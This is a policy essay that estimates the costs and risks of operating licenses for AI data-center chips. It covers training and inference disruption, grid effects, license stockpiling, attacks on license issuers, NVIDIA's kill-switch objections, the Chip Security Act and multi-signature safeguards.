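Nobody knows how often license renewals would fail, but we can work out what lapses would cost at an assumed rate. Suppose a company uses 100,000 licensed chips to train one large AI model for a year.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| License length, with no slack | 30 days | Illustrative |
| Renewals that finally fail | 1 in 100,000 | Illustrative |
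| Chips that stop when one lapses | All 100,000 | How most large training runs work |
| Length of each stop | 15 minutes | Meta's restart times, plus some repeated work |
| Length of a lapse across the whole fleet | 23 hours | O2's outage in 2018 |
| Frequency of such a lapse | Once in ten years | Illustrative |
| Price of one chip for one hour | $2.74 | Rental index for Nvidia's H100, October 2026 |

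The fleet needs

100,000 × (365 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.22 million renewals a year,

so about 12 chips lapse. If each lapse stops the whole training job for a quarter of an hour, the company loses

12.2 × 100,000 × 0.25 ≈ 304,000 chip-hours a year,

where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The rare lapse of the whole fleet costs 2.3 million chip-hours when it happens, or 230,000 a year on average. The fleet can supply 876 million chip-hours a year, so each kind of lapse takes about 0.03 percent of its capacity.

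| | One chip lapses | Whole fleet lapses |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 12 times a year | Once in ten years |
| Loss each time | 25,000 chip-hours, or $68,500 | 2.3 million chip-hours, or $6.3 million |
| Average loss per year | 304,000 chip-hours, or $0.83 million | 230,000 chip-hours, or $0.63 million |
| Share of yearly capacity | 0.035% | 0.026% |

The average losses are similar, but a fleet-wide lapse loses 92 times as much work as a single stop. The company can budget for a dozen short stops. It would lose nothing to a fleet-wide lapse in most years, but when one happened, it would lose almost a full day's work at once. If the issuer's failure also stopped every other company's chips, customers couldn't rent replacements elsewhere.

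The results depend heavily on the assumed failure rate, and also on how often licenses are renewed. If one renewal in 1,000 finally failed, the single-chip lapses would take away 3.5 percent of capacity, worth $83 million a year. At the original rate of one in 100,000, renewing licenses twice a day would produce 730 lapses a year and remove 2.1 percent of capacity.

### Choosing a price

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. A 23-hour lapse would cost $6.3 million at the transaction price and $8.1 million at the advertised price.

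Either figure could soon be out of date. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes rental prices rising during the year while the prices of AI tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) plunged. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips in recent weeks. Rental prices may have risen over the year and then begun to slip.

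A rental price also measures only the value of the idle chips, not the staff time spent on the outage, any compensation owed to customers, or whatever those customers lose when a service they depend on stops. A company racing a competitor might care more about a day's delay to a new model than about $6 million.

### Why one missing chip can stop a training run

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips finish one step before any of them starts the next. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange these calculations, called gradients, add them together and apply the total. If one chip halts, the others can't compute the total. The halted chip may also hold a part of the model that other chips need.

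Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how Meta restarts a job after a chip fails:

1. The operator finds a replacement chip. This can take five minutes if the whole job goes back to the scheduling system, but much less if spare chips are standing by.
2. All the chips reconnect to one another. This takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
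3. The chips load the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.
4. They run the first new step, which can take several minutes. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

The whole restart takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 chips. The chips must then repeat any work done since the last checkpoint, which is five minutes of work on average if they save one every ten minutes. Together, these make up the 15 minutes in the example. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the repeated work but not the restart time.

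Spare chips shorten the stoppage, but they also need valid licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, a spare that is switched on may use up its allowance while it waits, and one that is switched off loses the rest of its current license. If the issuer is down for long enough, the spares' licenses expire too. Without a spare, the job stays stopped until the lapsed chip gets a new license or the operator rearranges the work to run on fewer chips.

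A license lapse is easier to plan for than a chip failure, because the operator knows how much of the license's allowance remains. If a renewal keeps failing, the operator can schedule a pause right after a checkpoint and replace the chip then.

Meta has also developed a way to keep most of the chips working. Salpekar and colleagues divide them into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others continue training. The restarted group copies their latest state before it rejoins. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the time the whole job was stopped from ten minutes to three. With three-minute stops, the data center would lose about 61,000 chip-hours to the 12 lapses in the example, plus the work each affected group missed while restarting.

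In synchronous training, the number of separate stops matters more than the number of lapsed chips, so a few simultaneous lapses disrupt the job less than the same number spread over the year. If all 12 chips lapsed at once and the operator had enough spares, the job would stop once instead of 12 times.

### Hardware already fails far more often

Twelve interruptions a year would be hard to notice in a cluster of this size. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that hardware and software faults would interrupt a job on 100,000 chips every 18 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, the job would train for only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent of the time. Meta therefore wanted a system that didn't stop every chip whenever a fault occurred.

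Other estimates are lower but of the same order of magnitude. The table scales each one to 100,000 chips, assuming failures rise in proportion to the number of chips.

| Cluster | Reported interruptions | Equivalent for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 training, 16,384 chips | 419 in 54 days | 17,300 a year |
| Meta's later training, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 10,500 a year |
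| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | One every 18 minutes | 29,200 a year |
| License lapses in the example | 1 in 100,000 renewals | 12 a year |

The Llama 3 figures come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the second row assumes eight chips per server. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes at 100,000 chips. *MCCL* (2026) calculates that a network link would fail about every 26 minutes at that scale, assuming one link per chip and an average link life of five years.

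Lapses would be as common as the hardware failures in Meta's estimate only if one renewal in 42 failed permanently, and a licensing system that unreliable would be unusable for other reasons. Isolated lapses are therefore a minor problem for an operator that already has checkpoints, spares and automatic restarts. Those precautions offer much less protection if the whole fleet's licenses lapse at once. Few hardware faults are comparable, and the closest is probably a power cut.

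Hardware failures could also make an issuer outage worse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip whose allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. If a technician or program powered an eight-chip server off and on after every interruption, about 230 to 640 chips a day would need new licenses before they could work again. During a ten-day issuer outage, the fleet would lose the use of about 2,300 to 6,400 chips this way, even if every license was valid for a month. An operator might therefore leave faulty servers on as long as possible.

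A lapse would also be harder to diagnose if the chip kept running. In the off-switch design, a chip with one blocked circuit might produce wrong answers instead of an error message. Meta has had a similar problem with chips that miscalculate without reporting a fault. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. A license check should therefore stop the whole chip and report the reason as soon as the license for any part of the chip lapses.

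### Running a finished model

*Inference* is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. An inference service usually runs many copies of the model, and the copies don't wait for one another. Suppose the 100,000 chips are divided into 1,000 groups of 100, each running one copy. A lapse stops one group, and the operator's software sends new requests to the other 999. A 15-minute stop would lose 25 chip-hours, compared with 25,000 if all the chips stopped. Twelve such lapses a year would lose about 300 chip-hours.

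The groups can be large because some models are too big for one chip. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, has many specialized parts spread over different chips, and a request may need any of them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) proposes a faster way to recover such a service when hardware fails. It cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. A chip with a lapsed license needs only a new license, so it could return to service much sooner if the issuer was working.

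A license lapse across the whole fleet disrupts inference more than training. A training run that stops for 23 hours can resume from its checkpoint and finish about a day late, but a customer who needed an answer during those hours will have gone without it or found another provider. After a partial lapse, an operator that uses its chips for both could move some working chips from training to inference. It can't do this when every chip has stopped.

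### Effects on the power grid

Electricity supply and demand must stay closely matched. If a large group of customers suddenly stops drawing power, the grid's frequency and voltage rise until generators reduce their output. If they rise too far, some power stations will disconnect to protect their equipment, which may leave the grid short of power.

On July 10, 2024, data centers in northern Virginia suddenly removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation reported in January 2025 that a transmission line fault had caused a rapid series of voltage dips, and the data centers' own protective equipment had responded by switching them to backup power. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators had to lower the voltage. Nobody lost power, but the operators had not expected so much demand to disappear at once.

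Halting the 100,000 chips in the example would have a much smaller effect. An H100 can draw about 700 watts at full load. If a halted one still draws 100, then the fleet sheds

100,000 × 600 watts = 60 megawatts,

or 4 percent of the demand lost in Virginia. Savings on cooling and other equipment might raise the total to about 100 megawatts. On the same grid, 60 megawatts would change the frequency by roughly 0.002 hertz if the effect were proportional.

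Large training clusters already cause power swings like this. When one chip fails in a synchronous job, the others soon run out of work, and at Meta's estimated failure rate that would happen 80 times a day. In 2025, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described several ways to smooth these swings, including batteries and extra calculations run only to keep power use steady. Chips halted by a lapsed license couldn't run those calculations, so a site that relied on that method would need batteries or some other protection.

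To match the Virginia event, 1.5 million to 2.5 million H100s in one region would have to halt almost at once, or fewer newer chips that draw more power. An issuer outage is unlikely to do this if licenses expire at different times, because chips would stop over days and generators could adjust. A shared expiration date, a firmware fault triggered by the date, or an attacker able to send a stop command to every chip could halt them together. A small or isolated grid could have trouble if far fewer chips halted.

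Restoring the licenses could cause the opposite problem if millions of chips resumed work at once. Operators can avoid this by restarting the chips in groups, much as mobile networks reconnect phones in groups after an outage.

### Time for repairs is also time to evade

A company could prevent the 23-hour lapse by always keeping at least a day of running time on its chips. It could get this from slack, stored licenses or a grace period after expiry, but each would delay a deliberate halt by just as long.

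The table shows how much work 100,000 chips could do in that time, assuming each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in large training runs.

| Running time left on each chip | Past outage that it would cover | Work possible after a refusal | Rental value | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | O2, 23 hours | 2.4 million chip-hours | $6.6 million | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
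| 1 week | MathWorks sign-in, about 3 days | 16.8 million chip-hours | $46 million | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | MathWorks license activation, about 10 days | 72 million chip-hours | $197 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A one-day grace period would have been too short for Adobe's 28-hour outage, and a 30-day one would have been too short for the 35-day US government shutdown. But 30 days is long enough to train a large model from scratch. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With a 30-day grace period, the fleet could barely reach that threshold after the regulator had refused to renew its licenses.

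How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. A thief who gets 30 days of use from a chip that would otherwise have lasted five years loses more than 98 percent of its value, so allowing a month of use only slightly weakens the deterrent against theft. But a month could be far too long if the goal is to stop a training run that regulators consider dangerous, since the run might finish before the licenses expire.

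In an emergency, officials could order a data center's owner to shut it down, or could have its power cut off. A regulator could therefore reserve fast-expiring licenses for chips that officials can't reach or whose owners won't obey.

Frequent renewal can also reduce the conflict without weakening protection against outages. An honest owner can rely only on the least time a chip ever has left on its license, while an owner who has been refused renewal may have the most. If a 30-day license is renewed when seven days remain, an honest owner can count on seven days of protection against an outage, but a refused owner may be able to keep running for 30. An eight-day license renewed every day gives the same seven days of protection and limits the regulator's wait to eight days.

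Daily renewal would require 36.5 million renewals a year for the 100,000 chips, compared with about 1.6 million under the 30-day plan. The extra renewals needn't cause more lapses, because a chip would stop only after a week of failed attempts. But if the renewal program broke and nobody noticed, all those attempts would fail for the same reason.

A backup issuer could also protect owners. When a chip receives no new license, it has no way to detect whether the issuer refused it or broke down, but people at a second organization could find out. They would keep an up-to-date list of refused chips and sign licenses for all the others if the main issuer failed. Owners would then need less time in reserve. The backup would have to use separate computers and staff, and attackers would have a second signing key they could steal.

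### License stockpiling

An owner might build up a much larger reserve of licenses than the regulator intended. Licenses in the firmware design have no end date, and Petrie warns that owners could save them and keep their chips running after approvals stop.

Suppose the company in the example puts 10,000 of its 100,000 chips in storage but keeps collecting licenses for them. After a year, those chips have enough licenses to run for a year, or 87.6 million chip-hours. That is more than the whole fleet could run with 30 days of licenses per chip. In the regulator's records, the company would appear to have used its chips normally.

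Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to issue a chip more licenses only after the chip sends a signed report proving that it has used its old ones. The stored chips couldn't produce such reports, so they would stop receiving licenses. A cap on each chip's unused licenses would still leave honest owners some protection against an outage.

An end date on each license would also prevent long-term stockpiling, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. The main version of the off-switch design needs neither usage reports nor a clock, because owners can't collect its licenses in advance.

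Usage reports would create another way for honest owners to lose their licenses. If a software fault stopped 5,000 working chips from sending valid reports, the regulator would have no proof that the chips had used their old licenses and might refuse to send new ones. An isolated site would also need a way to send reports out, since a one-way data connection for incoming licenses couldn't carry them.

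## Whether past outages are good evidence about AI chip licenses

A critic of operating licenses could build this argument from past outages:

1. Competent organizations sometimes let credentials lapse.
2. When a device fails closed, a lapse becomes an outage.
3. Devices that depend on the same credential, issuer or software stop together.
4. A license meant to restrain a chip's owner rules out the improvised repairs that shortened some past outages.
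5. AI chips support services that people would miss.
6. Such licenses therefore carry a serious risk of *denial of service*, the loss of a system's use to people entitled to it, whether through accident or attack.

The argument applies even if licenses rarely fail, since one failure could stop a great many chips. But each step of the argument can be disputed, because a chip license would differ from most of the credentials that have lapsed so far.

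### Forgotten renewals

Ericsson, Google and Mozilla are capable companies, and each let a certificate expire that its customers depended on. But for most such companies, the credential was a minor part of their work. Ericsson's customers didn't know theirs existed, and Google's Chromecast certificate had needed no attention for ten years. An issuer of operating licenses would have a list of every chip, the owner would know when each license ran out, and both would handle renewals every few days or weeks. If the renewal process broke, someone would have a good chance of noticing before the licenses expired.

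This is a good reason not to treat forgotten certificates as typical of what would happen to licenses. But renewals also fail for other reasons. Mozilla knew about an end date but misunderstood how Firefox treated it, and MIT xPro's renewal program started on time but then stalled. Even the certificate authority Certainly left expired certificates on its own test sites.

A licensing system would also depend on credentials other than the licenses, such as the certificate for the issuer's website and the passwords or keys that the issuer's programs use to reach the equipment that signs licenses. Some of these might need renewal only every few years, and chip owners would never see them. ImprovMX broke its renewals by mishandling a credential of this kind. Routine licensing would therefore move part of the forgotten-certificate problem from the chips to the issuer, which would have far fewer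 credentials to track but could stop every chip by losing one.

### Reserves of running time

A chip that fails closed is one that stops working when its license lapses. Proponents can reply that a failed renewal needn't lead to a lapse. If licenses had still had eleven days left when renewals began to fail, chips would have kept working through the outages at Adobe, MathWorks and Let's Encrypt.

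That time helps only if somebody uses it, and nobody used MIT's thirty days of slack. A regulator can allow a long reserve if it wants to deter theft, but perhaps not if it wants to halt a dangerous training run. Past outages are therefore a much stronger argument against licenses designed to stop chips in an emergency than against licenses designed to make stolen chips worthless.

### What the chips would share

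Staggered end dates would spread the effects of an issuer's failure over days or weeks, an improvement on the single end date shared by Ericsson's switches or by Google's Chromecasts.

Even with staggered expiry dates, all the chips would depend on one issuer, and their owners would have no alternative if it stopped issuing licenses. Website owners could use other certificate authorities when Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates. Staggering the dates also wouldn't help if a firmware fault made every chip reject valid licenses.

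### Repairs without the issuer

SoftBank ended its outage by loading an older version of Ericsson's software. The owner of a licensed chip probably couldn't do the same. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* lists three security features that a chip would need, including rollback protection, which prevents anyone from returning to an older firmware version. This would stop owners from going back to a version that had no license check, but it would also stop an honest owner from going back to the last version that worked.

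A proponent might answer that companies improvised only because nobody had planned a repair, and that a regulator could plan one. For example, it could sign a fourteen-day emergency license for each chip in advance and leave these licenses with an independent organization, which would release them only if the issuer failed. The firmware design allows this because each license names a particular chip and can be stored until it is needed. The chip accepts only license numbers higher than any it has used, so the emergency license would need a high number, and the issuer would have to give every later license an even higher one.

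The same plan wouldn't work with the main version of Petrie's 2025 off-switch, because nobody can sign its licenses in advance. The critic's point about repairs applies most strongly to that design.

### The services that depend on the chips

NVIDIA's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar tracking, city traffic management and self-driving cars among the systems that contain the company's chips. These systems could stop if their chips were disabled, but the licensing proposals concern the specialized chips in AI data centers, and many of the products on NVIDIA's list contain other kinds. A scheme limited to data center chips wouldn't directly affect a hospital's scanner or a games console.

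A lapsed license could affect a hospital that sends its scans to an AI model in the cloud. Unlike a training run, a doctor waiting for an answer can't make up the lost hours later. A regulator could try to protect such users by giving longer licenses to chips that run essential services, but the O2 outage suggests that the regulator would miss some of them. London's bus signs went blank during that outage, and the passengers who relied on them had no reason to know that the signs used O2's network.

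Some customers would accept the risk of an outage. Petrie argues that chips with licenses might be sold to buyers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Their alternative is no chip, so they may tolerate an occasional outage. An owner who could have bought the same chip without a license takes on that risk with no benefit.

### The closest and most distant cases

Past cases resemble a chip license in different ways, and none resembles it in every way.

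| Past case | Like a chip license | Unlike a chip license |
|---|---|---|
| MathWorks sign-in, 2025 | Criminals attacked the only issuer, and paying customers couldn't get permission to run their software | Many customers could use license servers of their own |
| Windows Genuine Advantage, 2007 | A working issuer wrongly refused honest owners | The owners' PCs kept running with fewer functions |
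| MIT xPro, 2026 | A routine automatic renewal failed and nobody noticed | MIT could have used another issuer |
| DigiCert, 2024 | An issuer had to withdraw credentials from customers who had not misused them | The issuer canceled certificates early, which Petrie's firmware design has no way to do |
| Ericsson, 2018 | Identical equipment at different companies stopped at the same time | The owners couldn't see the certificate, and nobody had planned to renew it |
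| Secure Boot, 2026 | One issuer's certificates served PCs all over the world | The PCs ignored the end dates |

The MathWorks outage is the closest match to an AI chip license. Customers knew they needed permission, had paid for it, and lost it because of trouble at the issuer. Secure Boot and the expired certificate at Equifax are the least similar cases, because the PCs and the network kept running after the certificates expired.

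The Ericsson outage, the best known of these cases, is poor evidence about how a license would lapse, because the certificate was hidden and its expiry date went unnoticed. It is better evidence about what happens when identical equipment stops everywhere at once, because the slow diagnosis and gradual return of service had little to do with why the date was missed.

No past case combines a government that issues short-term licenses, a device that accepts no other issuer, and an owner who can't bypass the check. A licensing scheme could therefore fail in ways that these outages give no reason to expect.

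### Deliberate attacks

An attacker, unlike an accident, can time an outage to do the most harm. If 100,000 chips on thirty-day licenses share one end date and have ten days of slack, an accidental twelve-day breakdown of the issuer has only a 10 percent chance of stopping them all. An attacker who knows the end date and can cause the same breakdown can start it on the right day and be certain of stopping every chip.

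Staggering the end dates doesn't reduce the average damage from accidents, but it would limit this attacker to 10,000 chips.

Attackers can also interfere with the recovery. MathWorks needed 18 days to restore everything, apparently without further interference. An attacker who stayed in the network or had destroyed the backups could have made the outage longer. Criminals would have reason to attack a chip license system because a million idle chips would cost about $66 million a day at October's rental price, and they could demand a ransom to end the outage. A hostile government might simply want to stop a rival's AI systems.

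What an attacker can do depends on whether chips stop when licenses run out or when they receive an order to stop.

| Attack | Chips that need regular licenses | Chips that obey a remote stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the issuer's signing key | The thief can keep chips running but can't stop them | The thief can stop every chip at once |
| Disable the issuer | Chips stop as their licenses run out | Chips keep running |
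| Alter the issuer's records of approved owners | Chosen owners' chips stop as their licenses run out | Chosen owners' chips may stop at once |
| Send every chip harmful firmware | Chips may stop at once | Chips may stop at once |

An operating license has a safety advantage over a remote stop order. An attacker can't use a stolen signing key to halt anything, and one who disables the issuer must keep it disabled until the licenses run out, which gives the defenders time to respond.

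However, the response to a stolen key can still cause an outage. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fraudulent certificates. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT found 531 of them, including one used to spy on Google users in Iran. Browser makers responded by rejecting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those the Dutch government used on its own sites. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace the government's certificates.

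A chip regulator whose key leaked would have a similar choice. It could keep the key and let smugglers sign their own licenses, or retire the key and halt every honest owner's chip that didn't get a new public key in time. In the main version of Petrie's off-switch, no chip could get a new public key.

An advantage of concentrating the risk in one issuer is that the issuer can protect itself much better than thousands of ordinary companies can. It can keep its main keys offline, watch its networks around the clock and rehearse for attacks. Accidental expiries are weak evidence about whether that protection would hold, because they result mostly from inattention, and an organization can learn to renew certificates on time without becoming any harder to attack.

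### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

Some people have called for controls that could disable a chip remotely. In a 2025 post, NVIDIA argued that such a "kill switch" would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point of failure. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. NVIDIA believes good security uses several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut a system down. Governments and industry worked to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in computer processors, and NVIDIA considers it perverse to add a new weakness on purpose.

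NVIDIA also distinguished kill switches from the feature that erases a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on. An operating license for smuggled chips can't be optional, because the smuggler would opt out.

The parking-brake comparison fits a remote stop order better than a license, because Petrie's firmware design needs no remote access to the chip and an honest owner would know about the license before buying. But both create a single point of failure. A license check gives the owner's system no protection and makes it depend on one more organization, and no other layer can take over if that organization fails.

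NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to keep copies of the keys, so that it could read encrypted messages when it had legal authority. According to NVIDIA, researchers found flaws that malicious parties could exploit. The best-known flaw is a weaker precedent than that suggests. Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that a user could forge the data that gave the government its access, because the chip tested it with a check value of only 16 bits. A forger needed to try about

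2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536

possibilities, which a computer could do in under an hour or so. The user could then go on encrypting messages that the government couldn't read. Blaze's result is a warning that owners may defeat a control meant to restrain them. It doesn't show that outsiders could use such a control to shut down honest owners. The closer parallel is the government's store of keys, which would have been an obvious target, as a license issuer would be.

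NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, since buyers may avoid chips that a foreign government can stop. That gives it a reason to emphasize the danger, but it would also bear some of the cost if a licensing scheme went wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the American bill against chip smuggling, reply that it has nothing to do with kill switches. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, agrees with NVIDIA's slogan and writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware.

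Its main example of what the bill would require is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. To show that a chip is within 50 miles, or about 80 kilometers, the reply must arrive within roughly

(2 × 80) ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.0005 seconds,

and somewhat later if the estimate allows for the slower speed of light in fiber-optic cable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that owners could install the check as a software update and that it couldn't slow or stop a chip, even one that had moved.

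The reply is convincing about location checks, but "forbids" overstates the bill's wording. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the version introduced in Congress in May 2025, which did not mention kill switches. It would have told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, a phrase broad enough to include disabling them. That August, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), which dropped the study of such methods. It added a clause that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring the department to impose a kill switch, or anything else that might hinder what a chip can do.

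*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version for the annual defense bill, kept that clause. The clause is a rule of construction, which tells courts and officials how to read a law. Here it means that the bill doesn't order the department to require kill switches, but doesn't make them illegal either. A manufacturer could still add one, and the same list of rules preserves whatever powers the department has under other laws. An official who wanted operating licenses would have trouble finding authority for them in this bill, but could look for it in other laws.

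Other parts of the June text would also make it very different from licensing. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States or to products not designed or marketed for AI data centers, and it doesn't require the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Rehman points out that on-site inspections are one alternative to location checks.

The bill also treats a failed check differently. The chip keeps running while the company investigates or repairs the fault, and the department could require the company to report the chip if it still can't confirm the location after a reasonable time. If a server for location checks broke down for a week, honest owners might face questions, but their chips wouldn't stop. Failing open and requiring a report works better against companies that the government can find and punish than against smugglers.

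Within two years of the law taking effect, the department would have to assess possible stronger measures, including their reliability, their effect on chip performance and their chance of introducing new vulnerabilities. It could then take up to two more years to require them. The assessment would be a good opportunity to examine outages, though the kill-switch clause makes operating licenses unlikely to be among the measures.

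### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Office of Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

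On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of bills on chip exports for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act's part of the package as location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad.

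The chip industry has moved toward tracking but not toward kill switches. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled NVIDIA's staff saying in private that of course they could do it. In December 2025, NVIDIA described its monitoring service as optional for customers and repeated that its chips had no kill switches. By the end of November 2026, it had decided to require the service at AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States.

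*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a company with a base in Malaysia, one of the countries to which American exporters now need a permit to ship advanced chips. The executive was worried about delays but would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. This supports Petrie's idea that buyers might accept controls in return for access, though a tool that reports a chip's location is a much smaller imposition than a license that can stop the chip from working.

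The present bill gives little reason to fear that a location check could one day become a condition for running a chip. Making a chip stop after a missed location report would require a new decision and new technology on the chip. A critic could still worry, because a voluntary tool became compulsory for some customers within a year.

### Requiring several signatures

Proponents of licensing have proposed safeguards, mainly against abuse by whoever controls the chips. Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties before a chip accepts new rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could approve licenses in a similar way.

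Requiring more signatures makes a harmful update less likely, because the chip keeps running under its old rules unless the parties agree on an update. But it also makes an unwanted halt more likely, because the chip stops if they can't agree on a license.

To obtain an unauthorized license, a smuggler needs *k* signatures. To block every license, an attacker needs to stop enough parties that fewer than *k* remain, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them. The two numbers add up to

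*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1,

so with a fixed number of parties, each extra signature a smuggler has to obtain leaves an attacker with one fewer party to stop.

The table assumes that each party has a 1 percent chance of being unable to sign when owners need new licenses, and that these failures are independent.

| Signatures needed | Keys a smuggler must steal | Parties that must fail to stop licensing | Chance that licensing stops |
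|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | about 1 in 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring all five signatures is five times as likely to cause a halt as using a single issuer. Requiring any three of the five is better than a single issuer on both counts, so a majority rule is attractive.

These small probabilities, however, assume that the parties fail independently. If all five use the same signing software, one fault could stop them all, much as one version of Ericsson's software stopped both of SoftBank's switching centers. Political refusals are even less independent. Three allied governments might refuse licenses to a rival at the same time, and under a majority rule that would be enough to block the licenses. The owner would be denied service just as if a server had broken. Ansari's objection that license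 issuers could pressure other countries is about this danger, and outages caused by expired certificates are not evidence about it.

### A guaranteed minimum

Another safeguard would guarantee owners a minimum level of service that no issuer could take away. If the guarantee is built into each chip, so that it can always run at a tenth of its normal speed, honest owners can keep using their chips at that speed even if the issuer closes, loses its keys or turns hostile. But smugglers can too, as with any permanent slow mode.

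A regulator could instead guarantee a small number of whole chips. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips chooses 2,000 to run its most important services, and the regulator gives those chips one-year licenses that it can't cancel. If ordinary licensing then fails, the services continue at full speed on the 2,000 chips. If the regulator decides to refuse the owner, the most those chips can do before their licenses end is

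2,000 × 8,760 ≈ 17.5 million chip-hours,

which the whole fleet could do in

17,520,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 175 hours ≈ 7.3 days.

The guarantee thus gives an owner who is refused a license about as much computing as a one-week grace period for every chip. It protects essential services for up to a year instead of a week, but doesn't cover the other 98,000 chips. It also denies most of the fleet's computing power to anyone planning a large training run, because 2,000 chips would need a year to do what the whole fleet does in a week.

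This works only if the owner chooses the right 2,000 chips. Large AI models may need particular servers with fast connections between them. The protected chips could also rely on a database or login service running on chips that had stopped, and an owner who had never tested the arrangement might discover this only during an outage. The guarantee would also have to hold after a power cut. In the main version of the off-switch, the allowance returns to zero at every restart, so a one-year license would last only until the next restart.

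### Availability in the design papers

Petrie takes honest owners' needs seriously. The 2024 design includes spare licenses, and the 2025 off-switch paper includes plans for power cuts, lost connections and lost keys.

But the papers' estimates mostly cover the load on a working issuer. Forecasting how much running time chip owners would lose also requires estimating how often the issuer would fail and for how long, including failures caused by attackers. The papers' safeguards would make those failures rarer or shorter, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

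A regulator could still set a limit and design to meet it. Operators of computer services often promise 99.9 percent availability, which allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year. Averaged over ten years, that standard would let an issuer stop every chip in the world for 88 hours in a row, or more than three and a half days. A better rule would also limit the length of any one halt and the share of chips that could stop at the same time.

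The firmware version of licensing in Petrie's 2024 paper could provide some of the missing evidence, because it would use the same license-approval process as a version built into the hardware. A regulator could run that process for a year with volunteers, using chips that record a missing license but keep working. Each recorded lapse would have halted a chip under the real scheme, but no owner would lose computing time. The trial would measure ordinary failures well but reveal much less about attacks, because an attacker would gain little by disabling the license issuer if the chips kept working anyway.
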